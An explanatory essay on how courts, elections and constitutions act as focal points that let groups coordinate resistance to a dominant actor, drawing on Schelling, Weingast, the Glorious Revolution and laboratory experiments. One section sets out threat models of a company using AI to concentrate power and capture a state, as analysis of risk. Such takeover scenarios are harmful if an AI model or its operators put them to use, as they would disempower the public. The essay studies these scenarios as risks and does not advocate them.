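# Formal institutions as focal points for coordinating resistance to a dominant actor

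## The coordination problem behind resistance to a dominant actor

Courts, elections and constitutions restrain powerful people partly by force. A court can send bailiffs, and an election can remove an incumbent. Political scientists and economists have described another effect that does not require the institution to use force. News of a judgment or an election result reaches many people at once, and each of them learns that a ruler has crossed a line and that everyone else knows it too. This shared knowledge makes them more willing to act together. The political scientist Barry Weingast built the best-known model of this effect to explain why rulers obey constitutions they could break.

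The effect matters most for a *dominant actor*, meaning a ruler, government or company strong enough to defeat any one group in society but not a large enough coalition of groups. A dominant actor with the ministers and police chiefs on its side can ignore a court order and tilt an election. It still has reason to fear both, partly because its strength is limited. The psychologist Steven Pinker told Social Science Space that autocrats fear open knowledge of their failings because "no regime has the firepower to intimidate every last citizen". The dominant actor is safe as long as its opponents do not act at the same time, and they may fail to do so even when they all want the same thing.

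### Ten groups and a threshold of seven

A hypothetical society has ten groups, such as unions, churches, regions and business associations. The dominant actor commits a *transgression*, an act that breaks a limit on its power and harms at least one group. In this case, it harms all ten. The dominant actor backs down if at least seven groups resist. Otherwise, it wins and punishes any that resisted.

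Suppose reversing the transgression is worth 4 to every group, including those that did nothing. A group loses 1 by resisting, and a further 10 in punishment if the attempt fails. If it succeeds, each group that took part gains an extra 3, perhaps as seats in the next government or a role in writing the settlement. Each group must decide without knowing what the others will do.

| | Seven or more resist in total | Six or fewer resist in total |
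|---|---|---|
| A group that resists gets | 6 | −11 |
| A group that stays out gets | 4 | 0 |

If all ten groups resist, each gets 6, and a group that drops out gets only 4. If none resists, each gets 0, and a group that resists alone gets −11. Each outcome is therefore an *equilibrium*, meaning that no group gains by changing course alone. The grievance and the police are the same in both equilibria, which differ only in what the groups expect of one another.

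A group must be confident that enough others will resist before it joins them. If a group believes that either at least seven of the other nine will resist or at most five will, it does not expect its own decision to change the outcome. Joining gains it 2 in the first case and loses it 11 in the second, so it is better off joining only if it puts the chance of the first case above 11/13, or about 85 percent. A group that thinks success is 80 percent likely will therefore stay at home, even if it loathes the dominant actor.

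In a *coordination problem*, each person wants to act only if enough others act too. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson 2009) gives a two-player version, the "stag hunt". If both players are friendly, they get 5 each, and if both are aggressive, they get 2 each, but a friendly player facing an aggressive one gets nothing. Both outcomes in which the players act alike are equilibria, and players stuck in the worse one need leadership or some joint affirmation to get out of it.

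Resistance by all ten groups is an equilibrium only because participants get the extra 3. Without it, a group that resists with the other nine gets 3, while a group that stays out gets 4, since the other nine are enough to win. Resistance by exactly seven groups is still an equilibrium, because the attempt would fail if any of them left, but every group would rather be among the three that stay out. In *Rational Ritual*, a book on how public ceremonies help people act together, Chwe (2001) distinguishes this free-rider problem from the coordination problem. Free riders need a new motive, such as a penalty for shirking, whereas people with a coordination problem already have the motive and need only confidence that the others will act.

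Chwe treats rebellion as a coordination problem because a bigger crowd makes success more likely and arrest less likely. Participants can differ in how many others they need before joining, as long as a larger turnout never makes anyone less willing. Militants may turn out with a handful of others, for example, while moderates wait for a crowd. But even with safety in numbers, confidence that others will turn out can be a reason to stay home if bystanders would get all the same benefits from success.

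### Focal points

Since both outcomes are equilibria, the groups cannot tell from the payoffs alone which one to expect. In *Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) studied how people coordinate in such cases when they cannot talk. He asked what he admitted was an unscientific sample to imagine meeting someone in New York City with no agreed place or time. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Schelling conceded that the station's popularity might reflect the respondents' location in New Haven, Connecticut. When a prize depended on naming the same side of a coin as one's partner, 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails.

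Noon and heads are *focal points*, salient options or events on which people's expectations of one another converge. A focal point needs to be conspicuous, and it helps greatly if it is unique. On one of Schelling's maps, with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who went to the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads went to four different ones. Similarly, people with a dozen comparable grievances may find it harder to settle on a moment to act than people with one glaring grievance. Focal points can work even where interests diverge. In variants of the game that favoured one player, the disadvantaged player quite often accepted the obvious choice, knowing the other would expect it.

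Schelling applied the idea to riots. Would-be rioters have to know when and where to act. A leader can tell them, but the authorities can often identify and remove a leader. An "incident" can then serve as the signal instead, making each person confident of not acting alone.

Nobody can schedule an incident, but an institution can provide a steadier focal point. Leeson, Coyne and Boettke (2006), in *Converting social conflict*, quote Schelling's remark that coordination requires "the common acceptance of some source of suggestion". A constitution, or a court that interprets it, can be such a source for people who agree on little else. Leeson and colleagues argue that a focal point works without unanimous recognition and grows stronger as more people recognise it, which fits a case where seven groups out of ten are enough. Myerson argues that constitutional rules can constrain a leader when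 people would generally see a violation as disqualifying the violator from leadership.

### Private letters and public announcements

Suppose each of the ten groups receives a letter with proof that the dominant actor has emptied the treasury. All ten now know this, but none knows whether the others received a letter, so none has much more reason than before to expect the others to resist. The letter is a *private signal*, information that a person receives without knowing what others have received. If the groups had instead heard the same words over a loudspeaker while gathered in a square, they would have received a *public signal*, information that people receive knowing that others receive it too. A public signal creates *common knowledge*, which means that everyone knows a fact, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

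Chwe uses the price of bread in Egypt to show how much this difference can matter. The price stayed fixed for nearly thirty years, and when Anwar el-Sadat tried to raise it in 1977, major riots followed. Later governments instead shrank the loaf gradually and quietly mixed cheaper corn flour into the wheat. People could notice the smaller loaf without knowing how many others had noticed. Censors target mass meetings, flags and graffiti for the same reason, because these let people see what others are seeing.

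People can badly misjudge each other's opinions. Chwe cites a 1972 survey in which 15 percent of white Americans favoured racial segregation while 72 percent believed that most whites in their area did.

Chwe argues that public rituals produce common knowledge. When a monarch toured the country in procession, each onlooker saw both the monarch and the rest of the crowd watching. This helps a ruler because obedience, like resistance, is a coordination problem in which people submit more readily when they expect others to submit. But a public gathering can also help people coordinate against the ruler. Crowds at public executions in Europe, which were meant to display the sovereign's power, sometimes freed the condemned man.

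Chwe argues that people don't need to think through an endless chain of "she knows that he knows" to have common knowledge. They recognise it by rule of thumb, as when two friends catch each other's eye, and a looser version is enough, in which each person is, say, 90 percent sure that the others are 90 percent sure, and so on. Experiments support the rule of thumb. In De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, participants read stories about two people who learned of an event, such as a car crash. When the two had witnessed it together, participants were 87.7 percent confident that the characters knew of the event and still 72.5 percent confident of beliefs about beliefs six layers deep. Confidence in such deep beliefs was far lower when the characters had learned of the event separately. However, in 23.3 percent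 of cases participants wrongly judged that a character with one-sided information was entitled to beliefs of any depth, so people can see common knowledge where none exists.

Common knowledge also changes what people do. In the experiment reported in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (2014), participants decided whether to make hot dog buns, a gamble that depended on a butcher making the hot dogs. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, about 10 percent took the gamble when they learned the day's price privately, just under half when a messenger also told them something about what the butcher knew, and about 90 percent when a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone. Because the participants risked much less than people who could go to prison, these figures are weak evidence of how large the effect would be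 under real repression.

### What an institution can contribute

A court that rules against a dominant actor may *enforce* its ruling, if officers will free the prisoner or freeze the account. It may *inform*, if the judges have seen documents the public has not and the ruling reveals that the act was worse than people supposed. And it may *coordinate*, by giving everyone the same public signal at the same moment. One of these effects can occur without the others. A secret dossier that reaches each group separately informs the groups but does not coordinate them. A ruling on facts everybody knew, from a court nobody will obey, neither enforces nor informs, but it could still coordinate the ten groups and so move them from 0 each to 6.

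Legal scholars have made much the same distinction for ordinary law. In a lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?*, Richard McAdams added two reasons for compliance to fear of sanctions and respect for legitimate authority. A driver obeys a one-way sign because oncoming drivers have seen it too. A smoking ban may change behaviour by revealing that legislators think smoke is harmful and that public disapproval is growing. McAdams's *The Expressive Powers of Law* uses these effects to explain how some tribunals settle disputes without coercive power or legitimacy.

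The coordinating effect is hard to isolate in the field, where a prominent law is usually also backed by sanctions and seen as legitimate. McAdams and Nadler (2008), in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, therefore turned to experiments. In their earlier work, pairs of people played a game for real money, and a recommendation from a mechanical spinner shifted their choices, though the spinner had no authority or expertise. Their 2008 study held sanctions and legitimacy constant and found that a legal rule affected compliance in a property dispute only when the dispute had an element of coordination. They call the claim modest and think that other reasons for obeying the law usually matter more. Frederick Schauer, as summarised by Nadler (2017), holds that when law makes a difference, it is almost always through coercion.

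An unarmed court could still matter even if Schauer is right about that. A one-way sign applies to the same drivers it coordinates, whereas a constitutional limit applies to the dominant actor and everyone else needs to coordinate. If they succeed, they supply the coercion themselves. The experiments with spinners and property lines do not test this arrangement, so they support only one part of the argument, that a public statement can shift expectations without force behind it.

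An institution's *coordination value* is how much it helps people resist together, apart from any power to enforce its decisions. *Leverage* is the harm people can do to the dominant actor once they act together, by striking, withholding taxes or refusing orders. In the ten-group example, leverage sets the threshold at seven. If any single group could win alone, none would need a signal. If even ten were too few, resisting together would leave each group with −11, and even a very clear ruling would make no difference. An institution therefore has coordination value only when people already have enough leverage, which a court ruling does not give them.

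### An AI company and a captured state

Most writing on these questions is about kings, presidents and juntas, but some researchers now worry about a company or small group that controls advanced AI. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world, though with high uncertainty about its scope. It describes three routes that could reinforce one another: seizing institutions with the help of AI, growing rich enough to bypass them, and eroding people's ability to understand events and coordinate in their own interest. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs reserve "extreme" for cases where a small group severely disempowers most people and the order becomes too entrenched to contest. They include corporate capture of governing bodies among the routes and argue that automation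 could take away the bargaining power people have had through their labour and cooperation.

Parts of the AI industry are already concentrated. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83 percent by value in the first quarter of 2026, and report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. This falls far short of controlling a government. 80,000 Hours notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and that competition between developers might keep strong AI spread among many actors.

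The same profile tells a fictional story about a firm called Apex AI. By 2032 in the story, AI companies pay most federal taxes, and Apex holds three of the nine seats on the council that directs American AI development. By 2035, news analysis, personal AI advisers and government briefings all pass through systems that Apex and a partner firm control. The executives never need to break a rule openly, because they can get what they want through thousands of small nudges.

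A variant of the story tests the coordination argument more directly. One AI company governs a country through a *captured state*, whose officials serve a private actor while its formal institutions stay in place. Judges still hear cases and publish rulings, elections still take place on schedule, and the statutes that limit the company have not been repealed. The company can defy any one of these. Its AI also delivers much of the news that people read and does much of the state's daily work, from tax assessments to permits. Then the company commits a transgression, and a court rules against it. The ruling could fail because people never learn that others have heard of it, or because they all learn this but no longer have any way to hurt the company.

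## Weingast's model of how shared rules limit a ruler

The ten groups in the earlier example all suffered the same harm. A dominant actor can avoid uniting its opponents by using *divide and conquer*, which means harming one group (the *victim*) and paying another (the *beneficiary*) not to resist, for example with a share of what it took from the victim. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) built a game around this problem to study when a limit on government is a *self-enforcing limit*, one that the dominant actor respects out of self-interest because it expects others to resist a breach.

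### A sovereign and two groups

The players are a sovereign, who is the dominant actor, and two groups, A and B. The sovereign moves first and can harm A, B, both or neither. Both groups see what it has done, and each then decides whether to challenge the sovereign or acquiesce, without knowing the other's choice. A challenge succeeds only if both groups join it.

Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, assigned payoffs to the game so that people could play it for money. Without a transgression or a challenge, the sovereign gets 6 and each group gets 8. A transgression costs its victim 6, of which the sovereign gains 3 and the other 3 are lost. If the sovereign harms only one group, it passes 1 of its 3 to the other group. Challenging costs a group 1 whether or not it works, and a successful challenge reverses the harm and leaves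 the sovereign with 0. The table lists the payoffs in the order sovereign, A, B.

| The sovereign's choice | Neither challenges | Only A challenges | Only B challenges | Both challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm nobody | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Harm A and pay B | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Harm B and pay A | 8, 9, 2 | 8, 8, 2 | 8, 9, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Harm both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |

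The three players together have 22 if the sovereign harms nobody, 19 if it divides and conquers, and 16 if it robs both groups, but the sovereign's own share rises as the total falls.

### Why divide and conquer wins a single round

If the sovereign harms both groups, they face the stag hunt described earlier. A group that challenges gets 7 if the other joins and 1 if it does not, while a group that acquiesces gets 2 either way. So challenging is worthwhile if a group thinks the chance of the other joining is above one in six. The ten groups needed far more confidence that others would join, because they stood to lose much more than 1 if they failed.

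Now suppose the sovereign harms A and pays B. B gets 9 if it acquiesces, 7 if it challenges with A, and 8 if it challenges alone. B therefore acquiesces whatever it expects A to do. A can work this out, so it acquiesces too and keeps 2 rather than the 1 it would get by challenging alone. The sovereign gets 8 instead of the 6 it would have had by behaving well.

The payment to B is unnecessary in a single round. Without it, B would have 8 by staying out and 7 after a successful challenge, so the cost of challenging is enough to deter B.

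If the game is played once, it has three equilibria (leaving aside those in which players choose at random). The sovereign robs both groups and neither resists, or it robs only A and B acquiesces, or it robs only B and A acquiesces. Robbing neither group is not an equilibrium, because even if A and B were sure to unite against a sovereign that robbed both of them, it would rob just one.

Better information would not help A, because B has no motive to challenge the sovereign. B already knows about the transgression and would stay out even if it were certain that A would challenge. A public signal could make B more confident that A will act, but it would not give B a reason to join. Promises between the groups would not help either. As Cason and Mui point out, a self-interested beneficiary has no reason to keep a promise to challenge, so the victim has no reason to believe it. If a court publicly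 condemned the sovereign for robbing A, and the players never expected to meet again, B would still take the money.

### How repetition gives the beneficiary a motive

Weingast's solution was to have the same players repeat the game with no known end. The groups can then follow *trigger strategies*, in which one lapse permanently changes behaviour. Each group challenges every transgression, including one it profits from, as long as the other group has always done the same. If the other group ever acquiesces, the first group never helps it again. The sovereign leaves both groups alone until one of them lets a transgression pass, and then robs both in every round.

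Suppose the sovereign tests this arrangement by robbing A and offering B the usual 1. If B accepts, it gets 9 now and 2 in every later round, because A will not help it again. If B joins A in challenging the sovereign, it gets 7 now and 8 in every later round. Challenging therefore gives B 2 less now but 6 more in each later round.

Whether this is a good trade depends on B's *discount factor*, written δ, which is the value today of one unit in the next round. An extra 6 in every later round is worth 6δ/(1 − δ) today. This exceeds 2 when δ is above 1/4, the threshold that Cason and Mui give, so B can be quite impatient and still gain by defending A. The payment now matters, though, because the threshold would be 1/7 with no payment and 2/5 if the sovereign gave B the entire 3.

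The threat of a joint challenge deters even a ruler who cares nothing for the future, because the challenge would cut the sovereign's payoff from 6 to 0 in the same round as the transgression. Concern for reputation is a weaker deterrent for such a ruler, since a king who defaults on a loan keeps the money now and finds it harder to borrow only later. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, note that kings fighting for survival cared little about the future, and that European rulers often broke their financial promises during major wars.

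Repetition gives B a reason to want a successful challenge, but B still needs to believe that A is likely enough to join. If δ is 1/2, B's discounted payoffs from challenging total 15 if A joins and 10 if it does not, compared with 11 from acquiescing. B should therefore challenge if it thinks A is more than 20 percent likely to join. Public signals can now help, because B's choice depends on what it expects A to do.

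### Why many equilibria remain

The repeated game has other equilibria besides the one with trigger strategies. In one of them, the sovereign robs A and pays B in every round, and neither group challenges unless the sovereign harms both at once. B gets 9 per round, compared with 8 when the sovereign behaves well, and would not give this up however patient it was. With δ at 1/2, B's payoffs in this equilibrium are worth 18, compared with 15 if it successfully defends A.

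Here the groups have coordinated on a rule that protects B but not A. They would unite if the sovereign robbed both of them, and without that threat the sovereign would do so and take 12.

B's choice therefore depends on how it expects to be treated after abandoning A. B takes the money if it expects the sovereign to keep paying, but defends A if it expects to be robbed as soon as A stops helping. The payoffs in the table are the same in both cases. In Weingast's terms, policing a government is a coordination problem with asymmetries, which people find hard to resolve on their own. The groups must agree on one equilibrium, but they want different ones.

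Repetition can also help the sovereign. Cason and Mui observe that Weingast let the groups respond to past behaviour but did not consider a sovereign that singles out a disloyal beneficiary. If B challenges on A's behalf, the sovereign can make B the next victim and offer A the payment. B may stay quiet for fear that A will accept, even if B dislikes the robbery enough to act against its own interest. In Cason and Mui's laboratory experiments, divide and conquer remained common with repetition alone.

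### What a written constitution can add

A written constitution can help settle which equilibrium people expect, although it changes none of the payoffs. The sovereign is as strong as before, and B still gets 9 by acquiescing once when the sovereign robs A. But if A and B have publicly agreed on a list of acts that a sovereign may not commit against anyone, B knows that robbing A counts as a transgression and that A will treat B's acquiescence as a betrayal. The list has to cover harms to each group and oblige both to respond, because a list of harms to B alone would support the equilibrium that B already prefers.

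Weingast (2005), in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, returned to the game of a sovereign and two citizens and argued that constitutions often emerge from crises. He wrote that a constitution provides a "focal solution" that lets citizens "act in concert and police their government" (quoted in Young 2023, *The limits of generality for constitutional design*). Young calls coordination the most compelling explanation of why constitutions bind officials in the United States and many other countries.

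The idea predates Weingast's model. In *Why a Constitution?* (1989), the political theorist Russell Hardin compared a constitution to a convention, such as driving on one side of the road, which people follow because others do. He distinguished it from a contract, which the state can enforce, because nobody stands above the state to enforce its constitution. Peter Ordeshook took a similar view in *Constitutional Stability* (1992). Adam Przeworski applied similar reasoning to pacts between political rivals in *Democracy and the Market* (1991). A party that loses an election accepts the result if it expects to do better by competing again than by fighting, in which case the pact needs no outside enforcer.

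In a pure convention, everyone is content with whichever rule the others follow. In Weingast's model, the sovereign can change this by paying some people to prefer a worse rule. This is Weingast's main addition to the earlier arguments, and it gives less reason for optimism than the comparison with traffic suggests.

The game also assumes that both groups see each transgression and recognise it as one. Later models relax this assumption. In *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2006), citizens judge the government from private signals such as their own welfare. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast 2014) treats law as a shared scheme for classifying acts, which helps people decide what to punish.

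### England before and after 1688

The argument's best-known historical application is England's Glorious Revolution. The Stuart kings, who ruled for most of the seventeenth century, were short of money and fought with Parliament over how to raise it. In 1688 the Dutch prince William of Orange landed with an army, and King James II fled. Parliament gave the crown to William and his wife Mary, and issued a Declaration of Rights setting out what monarchs could not lawfully do.

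England already had such limits on paper. According to North and Weingast, a court ruled against royal grants of monopoly in 1601 and Parliament banned them in 1624, but the Crown evaded both decisions. Kings also demanded "forced loans", raising nearly £100,000 in 1617 that they did not repay until 1628. They dismissed chief justices who ruled against the Crown.

The later Stuarts divided their opponents for a time. The Whigs had tried to keep James off the throne, while the Tories supported the Crown. The Crown shut out much of the opposition by issuing new charters to the boroughs that elected members of Parliament. The rechartered boroughs returned 104 members in the mid-1680s, only one of them a Whig. James then turned on his supporters between 1686 and 1688, and they joined the Whigs to remove him. In the game's terms, he was getting 8 by harming one group, tried to get 12 by harming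 both, and ended up with 0. A ruler's supporters also have a coordination problem. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) argues that they need a court or council where they can jointly judge how the ruler treats them.

North and Weingast emphasise the institutions that followed. Parliament gained control over taxes and the right to audit spending. The king could no longer dismiss judges merely for displeasing him, and the Crown lost the special courts it had used to enforce its proclamations. North and Weingast give two reasons why monarchs kept to the new arrangements. First, Parliament had shown that it could remove a king, and the settlement set out in writing the conditions under which Parliament would do so again. Second, in return for its new powers, Parliament agreed to fund the government properly, which reduced the temptation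 to confiscate. Lenders seem to have believed in the change, as government borrowing grew more than tenfold between 1688 and 1697.

In *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, the historian Steven Pincus and the economist James Robinson agree that 1688 was a turning point but dispute this explanation, because they find very few new rules in the settlement. Parliament met every year from 1689, but the Declaration of Rights asked only for frequent parliaments, and a statute from the reign of Edward III had already called for annual ones. Parliament had also audited royal spending before, and it had abolished the most notorious of the royal courts in 1641. The threat of removal wasn't new either, since James's father, Charles I, had been executed in 1649.

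These findings are evidence against the claim that new rules restrained the Crown, but they are weaker evidence against Weingast's 1997 argument. According to Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, Weingast held that the main change was in coordinated support for Parliament's ancient rights, rather than in the rules themselves. If a country has two equilibria, a law can go unenforced in one decade and bind the ruler in the next. Pincus and Robinson themselves write that the change was in Parliament's ability to enforce existing laws.

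Pincus and Robinson explain that ability differently. They argue that trade had enriched merchants, manufacturers and town dwellers, and that this wealth had brought them political power. Many of the newly powerful were Whigs, and the Whig Party came to dominate a stronger Parliament. The Crown's opponents had thus gained leverage, and expectations adjusted to it. Pincus and Robinson also doubt that the country had reached any broad agreement. They count aborted rebellions in 1692, 1694, 1696, 1704, 1708 and 1722, and a civil war in 1715. One Tory bishop thought that only civil war could settle the quarrel between the parties.

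Partisans who hate each other can still agree on a few limits, since the model requires A and B only to defend each other against the sovereign. Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, offers some support for this narrower kind of agreement. He uses data on 750 members of the Restoration Parliament, which sat before the Revolution, to examine how elite coalitions formed and broke apart over three contested issues. He concludes that the Revolution and the settlement after 1702 contributed less to property rights than to building a solid elite coalition, within which Whigs and most Tories differed little on those issues.

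Narizny's *The Political-Economic Foundations of Representative Government* (2019) challenges the coordination account more directly. He argues that the Revolution resulted from the rise of agrarian capitalism and was neither innovative nor a compromise, and he denies that clever institutional design solved a problem between rival elites. In his view, landowners who made their money in markets did not depend on royal favour for their income, so they wanted a political system that guaranteed their equal rights, whereas elites who lived off state privileges had reason to protect the source of those privileges.

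In the model, Narizny's landowners are groups that the sovereign cannot easily buy off, which would make a limit easier to sustain. If the payment to B had no effect, the patience B needs would fall from 1/4 to 1/7. The landowners would still have to coordinate, because an independent landowner who rebels alone still loses. Their independence would also explain why the same constitution might restrain a ruler in one society and fail in another where the ruler controls most people's incomes. Economic independence may thus be a condition for the mechanism to work as well as a rival explanation of 1688.

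Cox defends part of the case for institutional design, using different institutions. Earlier kings had received customs revenue for life. Parliament granted it to William for six months, then another six, then one year, four years and five. To measure the effect, Cox takes the revenue T that Parliament could end in n years, discounts it at a rate r, and divides it by total revenue, including the permanent part P:

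T(1 + r)⁻ⁿ / (P + T)

William and Mary had an income of about £2.9 million a year, of which Cox counts about £0.69 million as permanent. Assuming that Parliament could end the rest within a year, and using a discount rate of 10 percent, Cox calculates that Parliament could withhold 69 percent of the present value of their income, compared with 7 percent for James II. Parliament also gained the power to block new government debt and to force out ministers through votes of censure. Tax receipts had averaged £1.53 million a year from 1665 to 1685 and had tripled by 1700. Cox attributes the increase to Parliament's greater willingness to pay once it could check how the Crown used the money.

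Critics point out that interest rates did not drop sharply after 1688, although one might expect them to if loans to the government had suddenly become safer. Cox answers that the amount of credit is a better measure, and so do Pincus and Robinson, who agree with him on little else about the settlement. Lenders had refused to lend the Stuarts much at any interest rate, so greater trust would show up first as more lending.

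Most of Cox's evidence concerns leverage. A Parliament that can cut off two-thirds of a king's income can hurt him badly, even if this doesn't change what the public expects. His example of the peacetime army is closer to pure coordination. The Bill of Rights, which put the Declaration into statute, forbade a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. A king who meant to crush Parliament would now have to break the law early in his preparations, which would give his opponents more time to organise. Cox also argues that constitutions can matter even as "cheap talk", particularly when one side struggles to act collectively and the other keeps trying to divide it.

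England therefore illustrates the model well but is a poor test of it. Wealth, party strength, parliamentary finance and expectations all shifted within a few decades, so the effect of any one of them is hard to isolate. Weingast had also been writing about the Revolution for years before he published the model, so its fit with the events is not a successful prediction. In addition, the coalition against James formed before anyone wrote the Declaration of Rights. James united his opponents by threatening all of them while a Dutch army was close at hand. The Declaration therefore could not have produced their agreement, though it may have helped to preserve it.

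### Why anyone respects the institutions

Independent judges and a Parliament that controlled taxation do not fully explain the restraint of later English monarchs. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson set out the problem with such explanations in *Parchment and Politics* (2011). A powerful ruler could ignore the judges and collect the taxes anyway, much as Charles I collected customs duties without Parliament's consent. An explanation must also show why anyone respects these institutions, and adding another institution to protect them would raise the same question.

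The coordination argument offers a way out of this regress without a final guardian, because people's expectations support one another. Suppose the king orders an official to collect an unauthorised tax. If the official expects merchants to refuse payment, courts to hold him liable and other officials to stand aside, he is better off refusing. His refusal gives the others more reason to expect refusals. Each person respects Parliament's authority because the rest do, and the king respects it because he expects them to.

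Weingast's model explains how respect for an institution can last, but it explains much less about how that respect begins, because expectations that others will obey the sovereign are just as self-reinforcing. The model also doesn't guarantee that the surviving rules will be fair. In the equilibrium where the sovereign robs A in every round, B's rights are secure and the sovereign faces a real limit. A constitution could similarly coordinate the defence of a privileged group for generations while leaving everyone else unprotected.

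Drafters also cannot choose any rule they like. Young points out that codifying a rule is useless if it flatly contradicts what people expect, and redundant if everyone already accepts it. A text can help when only some people share a belief about the limits of power and a common reference point can spread it further. Many scholars doubt that constitutions achieve even this, and Young cites several studies that find wide gaps between constitutional promises and government practice.

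Ambiguous wording creates a more specific problem for the model because it can let B plausibly deny that the sovereign has broken the rule. B can then take the payment without admitting that it has abandoned A, and A may not know whether B is dishonest or reads the text differently. Young compares two guarantees of free expression. In Poland's constitution, the freedom "shall be ensured to everyone". Iceland's allows restrictions for purposes such as public order, health and morals if they are "necessary and in agreement with democratic traditions". A government that closed an opposition newspaper could argue for years over whether it had met Iceland's conditions.

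Clear wording does not settle the matter permanently, because the meaning of words can change. Young cites the clause of the United States Constitution that lets Congress regulate "commerce" among the states. In the eighteenth century the word meant something close to trade. From the 1930s the Supreme Court read it to cover almost any economic activity, which expanded federal power without any change to the text. People who stand to gain from a new reading, whom Young calls political entrepreneurs, have an incentive to promote it.

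Young therefore suggests that constitutional designers may do better with rules about procedure than with broad statements of principle. When Parliament set time limits on William III's taxes, for example, everyone could see when his authority to collect a tax had run out, even if they disagreed about whether the tax was just.

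## Laboratory tests of coordinated resistance

In a laboratory, researchers can hold the payoffs fixed and vary only how long players stay together or what they can tell one another. Cason and Mui did this with Weingast's game of a sovereign and two groups, using the payoffs set out earlier. They recruited 378 students at two universities, one in the United States and one in Australia, to play the game repeatedly, and compared them with 144 students from an earlier study who had changed partners every round.

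In each group of three students, one was the leader, who played the sovereign, and the other two were responders. The instructions described the choices without political language: the leader picked one of four "earnings squares", and then each responder picked X or Y. After every round, all three saw what the others had done and earned.

### Repetition and private messages

In the repeated versions, the same three people stayed together for eight rounds, for fifty rounds, or until an eight-sided die came up 8. In half of the versions, the responders could also exchange messages after seeing the leader's choice. A message could state only the sender's intended action and was not binding. The leader knew the responders were communicating but could not read the messages. The table gives the results after the first 20 rounds, when players had some experience.

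| How long a group stays together | Leader transgresses: no messages | Leader transgresses: messages | Both resist divide and conquer: no messages | Both resist divide and conquer: messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Eight rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Until the die shows 8 | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
| Fifty rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |

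Responders who shared a grievance coordinated well. When leaders robbed both responders in the first ten rounds, the responders resisted together 69 percent of the time. Leaders soon learned to avoid robbing both, and from then on 95.5 percent of transgressions were divide and conquer.

Both responders saw the leader's choice and knew that the other had seen it, so any transgression was common knowledge. Leaders still transgressed in 92.5 percent of rounds when groups changed every round and nobody could communicate. An announcement of the transgression would have told the responders nothing new. They were uncertain about what the other responder would do.

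The version with the die is closest to Weingast's repeated game, which has no known end. A 7/8 chance of another round works like a discount factor of 0.875, far above the 1/4 that his trigger strategies require. Even so, repetition alone had no statistically significant effect in this version. In five of its six sessions, leaders transgressed in more than 93 percent of rounds, but in the sixth they did so in only 40 percent. With messages added, leaders transgressed in less than 40 percent of rounds in three sessions and more than 77 percent in the other three. A game with several equilibria would be expected to produce such a spread, but six sessions are too few to rule out ordinary differences between participants as the cause.

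Messages reduced transgression even among players who changed partners every round. This would be surprising if people cared only about their own earnings, because a beneficiary's promise to challenge the leader would then be worthless. Cason and Mui's explanation is that some people will give up money to see an unfair leader fail. A beneficiary who wants to keep the leader's payment has no reason to encourage the victim to resist, so an offer of support is believable.

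The results fit this explanation. When only the victim announced an intention to resist, the pair defeated divide and conquer in 1 to 4 percent of cases, depending on the version. When the beneficiary announced it too, they succeeded in 48 to 70 percent. But beneficiaries signalled support in only about three cases in ten.

Unlike a beneficiary's message, a court ruling can confirm the victim's complaint without revealing whether the beneficiaries will act on it. In these games, the victim's own call for help had almost no effect. A ruling might do better if it prompted beneficiaries to commit themselves, for example by giving them an occasion to condemn the leader publicly, but the experiment did not test this.

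### Retaliation against beneficiaries who resist

Repetition also let leaders punish beneficiaries who sided with the victim. Cason and Mui looked at eight-round games in which the leader transgressed in at least six rounds. In nine of these games, the beneficiary had challenged alone in the first round, and the leader then targeted that player in eight. In another 13, both responders had challenged, and the leader then targeted the beneficiary in ten. These games overrepresent successful leaders, but in a regression covering all the repeated versions, leaders were also more likely to switch victims after a beneficiary resisted. Resistance by the victim had no significant effect on the leader's choice of target.

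Helping the victim could bring retaliation, but beneficiaries still had something to gain from it, since leaders seldom gave up unless the beneficiary resisted. Leaders tried divide and conquer and later stopped transgressing in 30 eight-round games, and the beneficiary had resisted in 26 of them.

To test whether fear of retaliation kept beneficiaries from resisting, Cason and Mui ran another version of the eight-round game without messages. The same three people stayed together, but the computer randomly swapped the two responders' labels each round so that the leader couldn't tell which of them had resisted. The share of beneficiaries who resisted rose from 12.8 to 30.2 percent, and joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 percent. In the ordinary eight-round game, messages had raised joint resistance only to 16.0 percent.

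Cason and Mui attribute the increase to the leader's inability to retaliate. But swapping the labels also kept the leader from rewarding the same person every time. With fixed labels, a permanent beneficiary gets 9 each round, compared with 8 under a leader who behaves well. With random labels, the same player gets 9 in some rounds and 2 in others, averaging 5.5, so even a selfish beneficiary has reason to want the robbery stopped. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the increase came from protection against retaliation and how much from the loss of a secure privilege.

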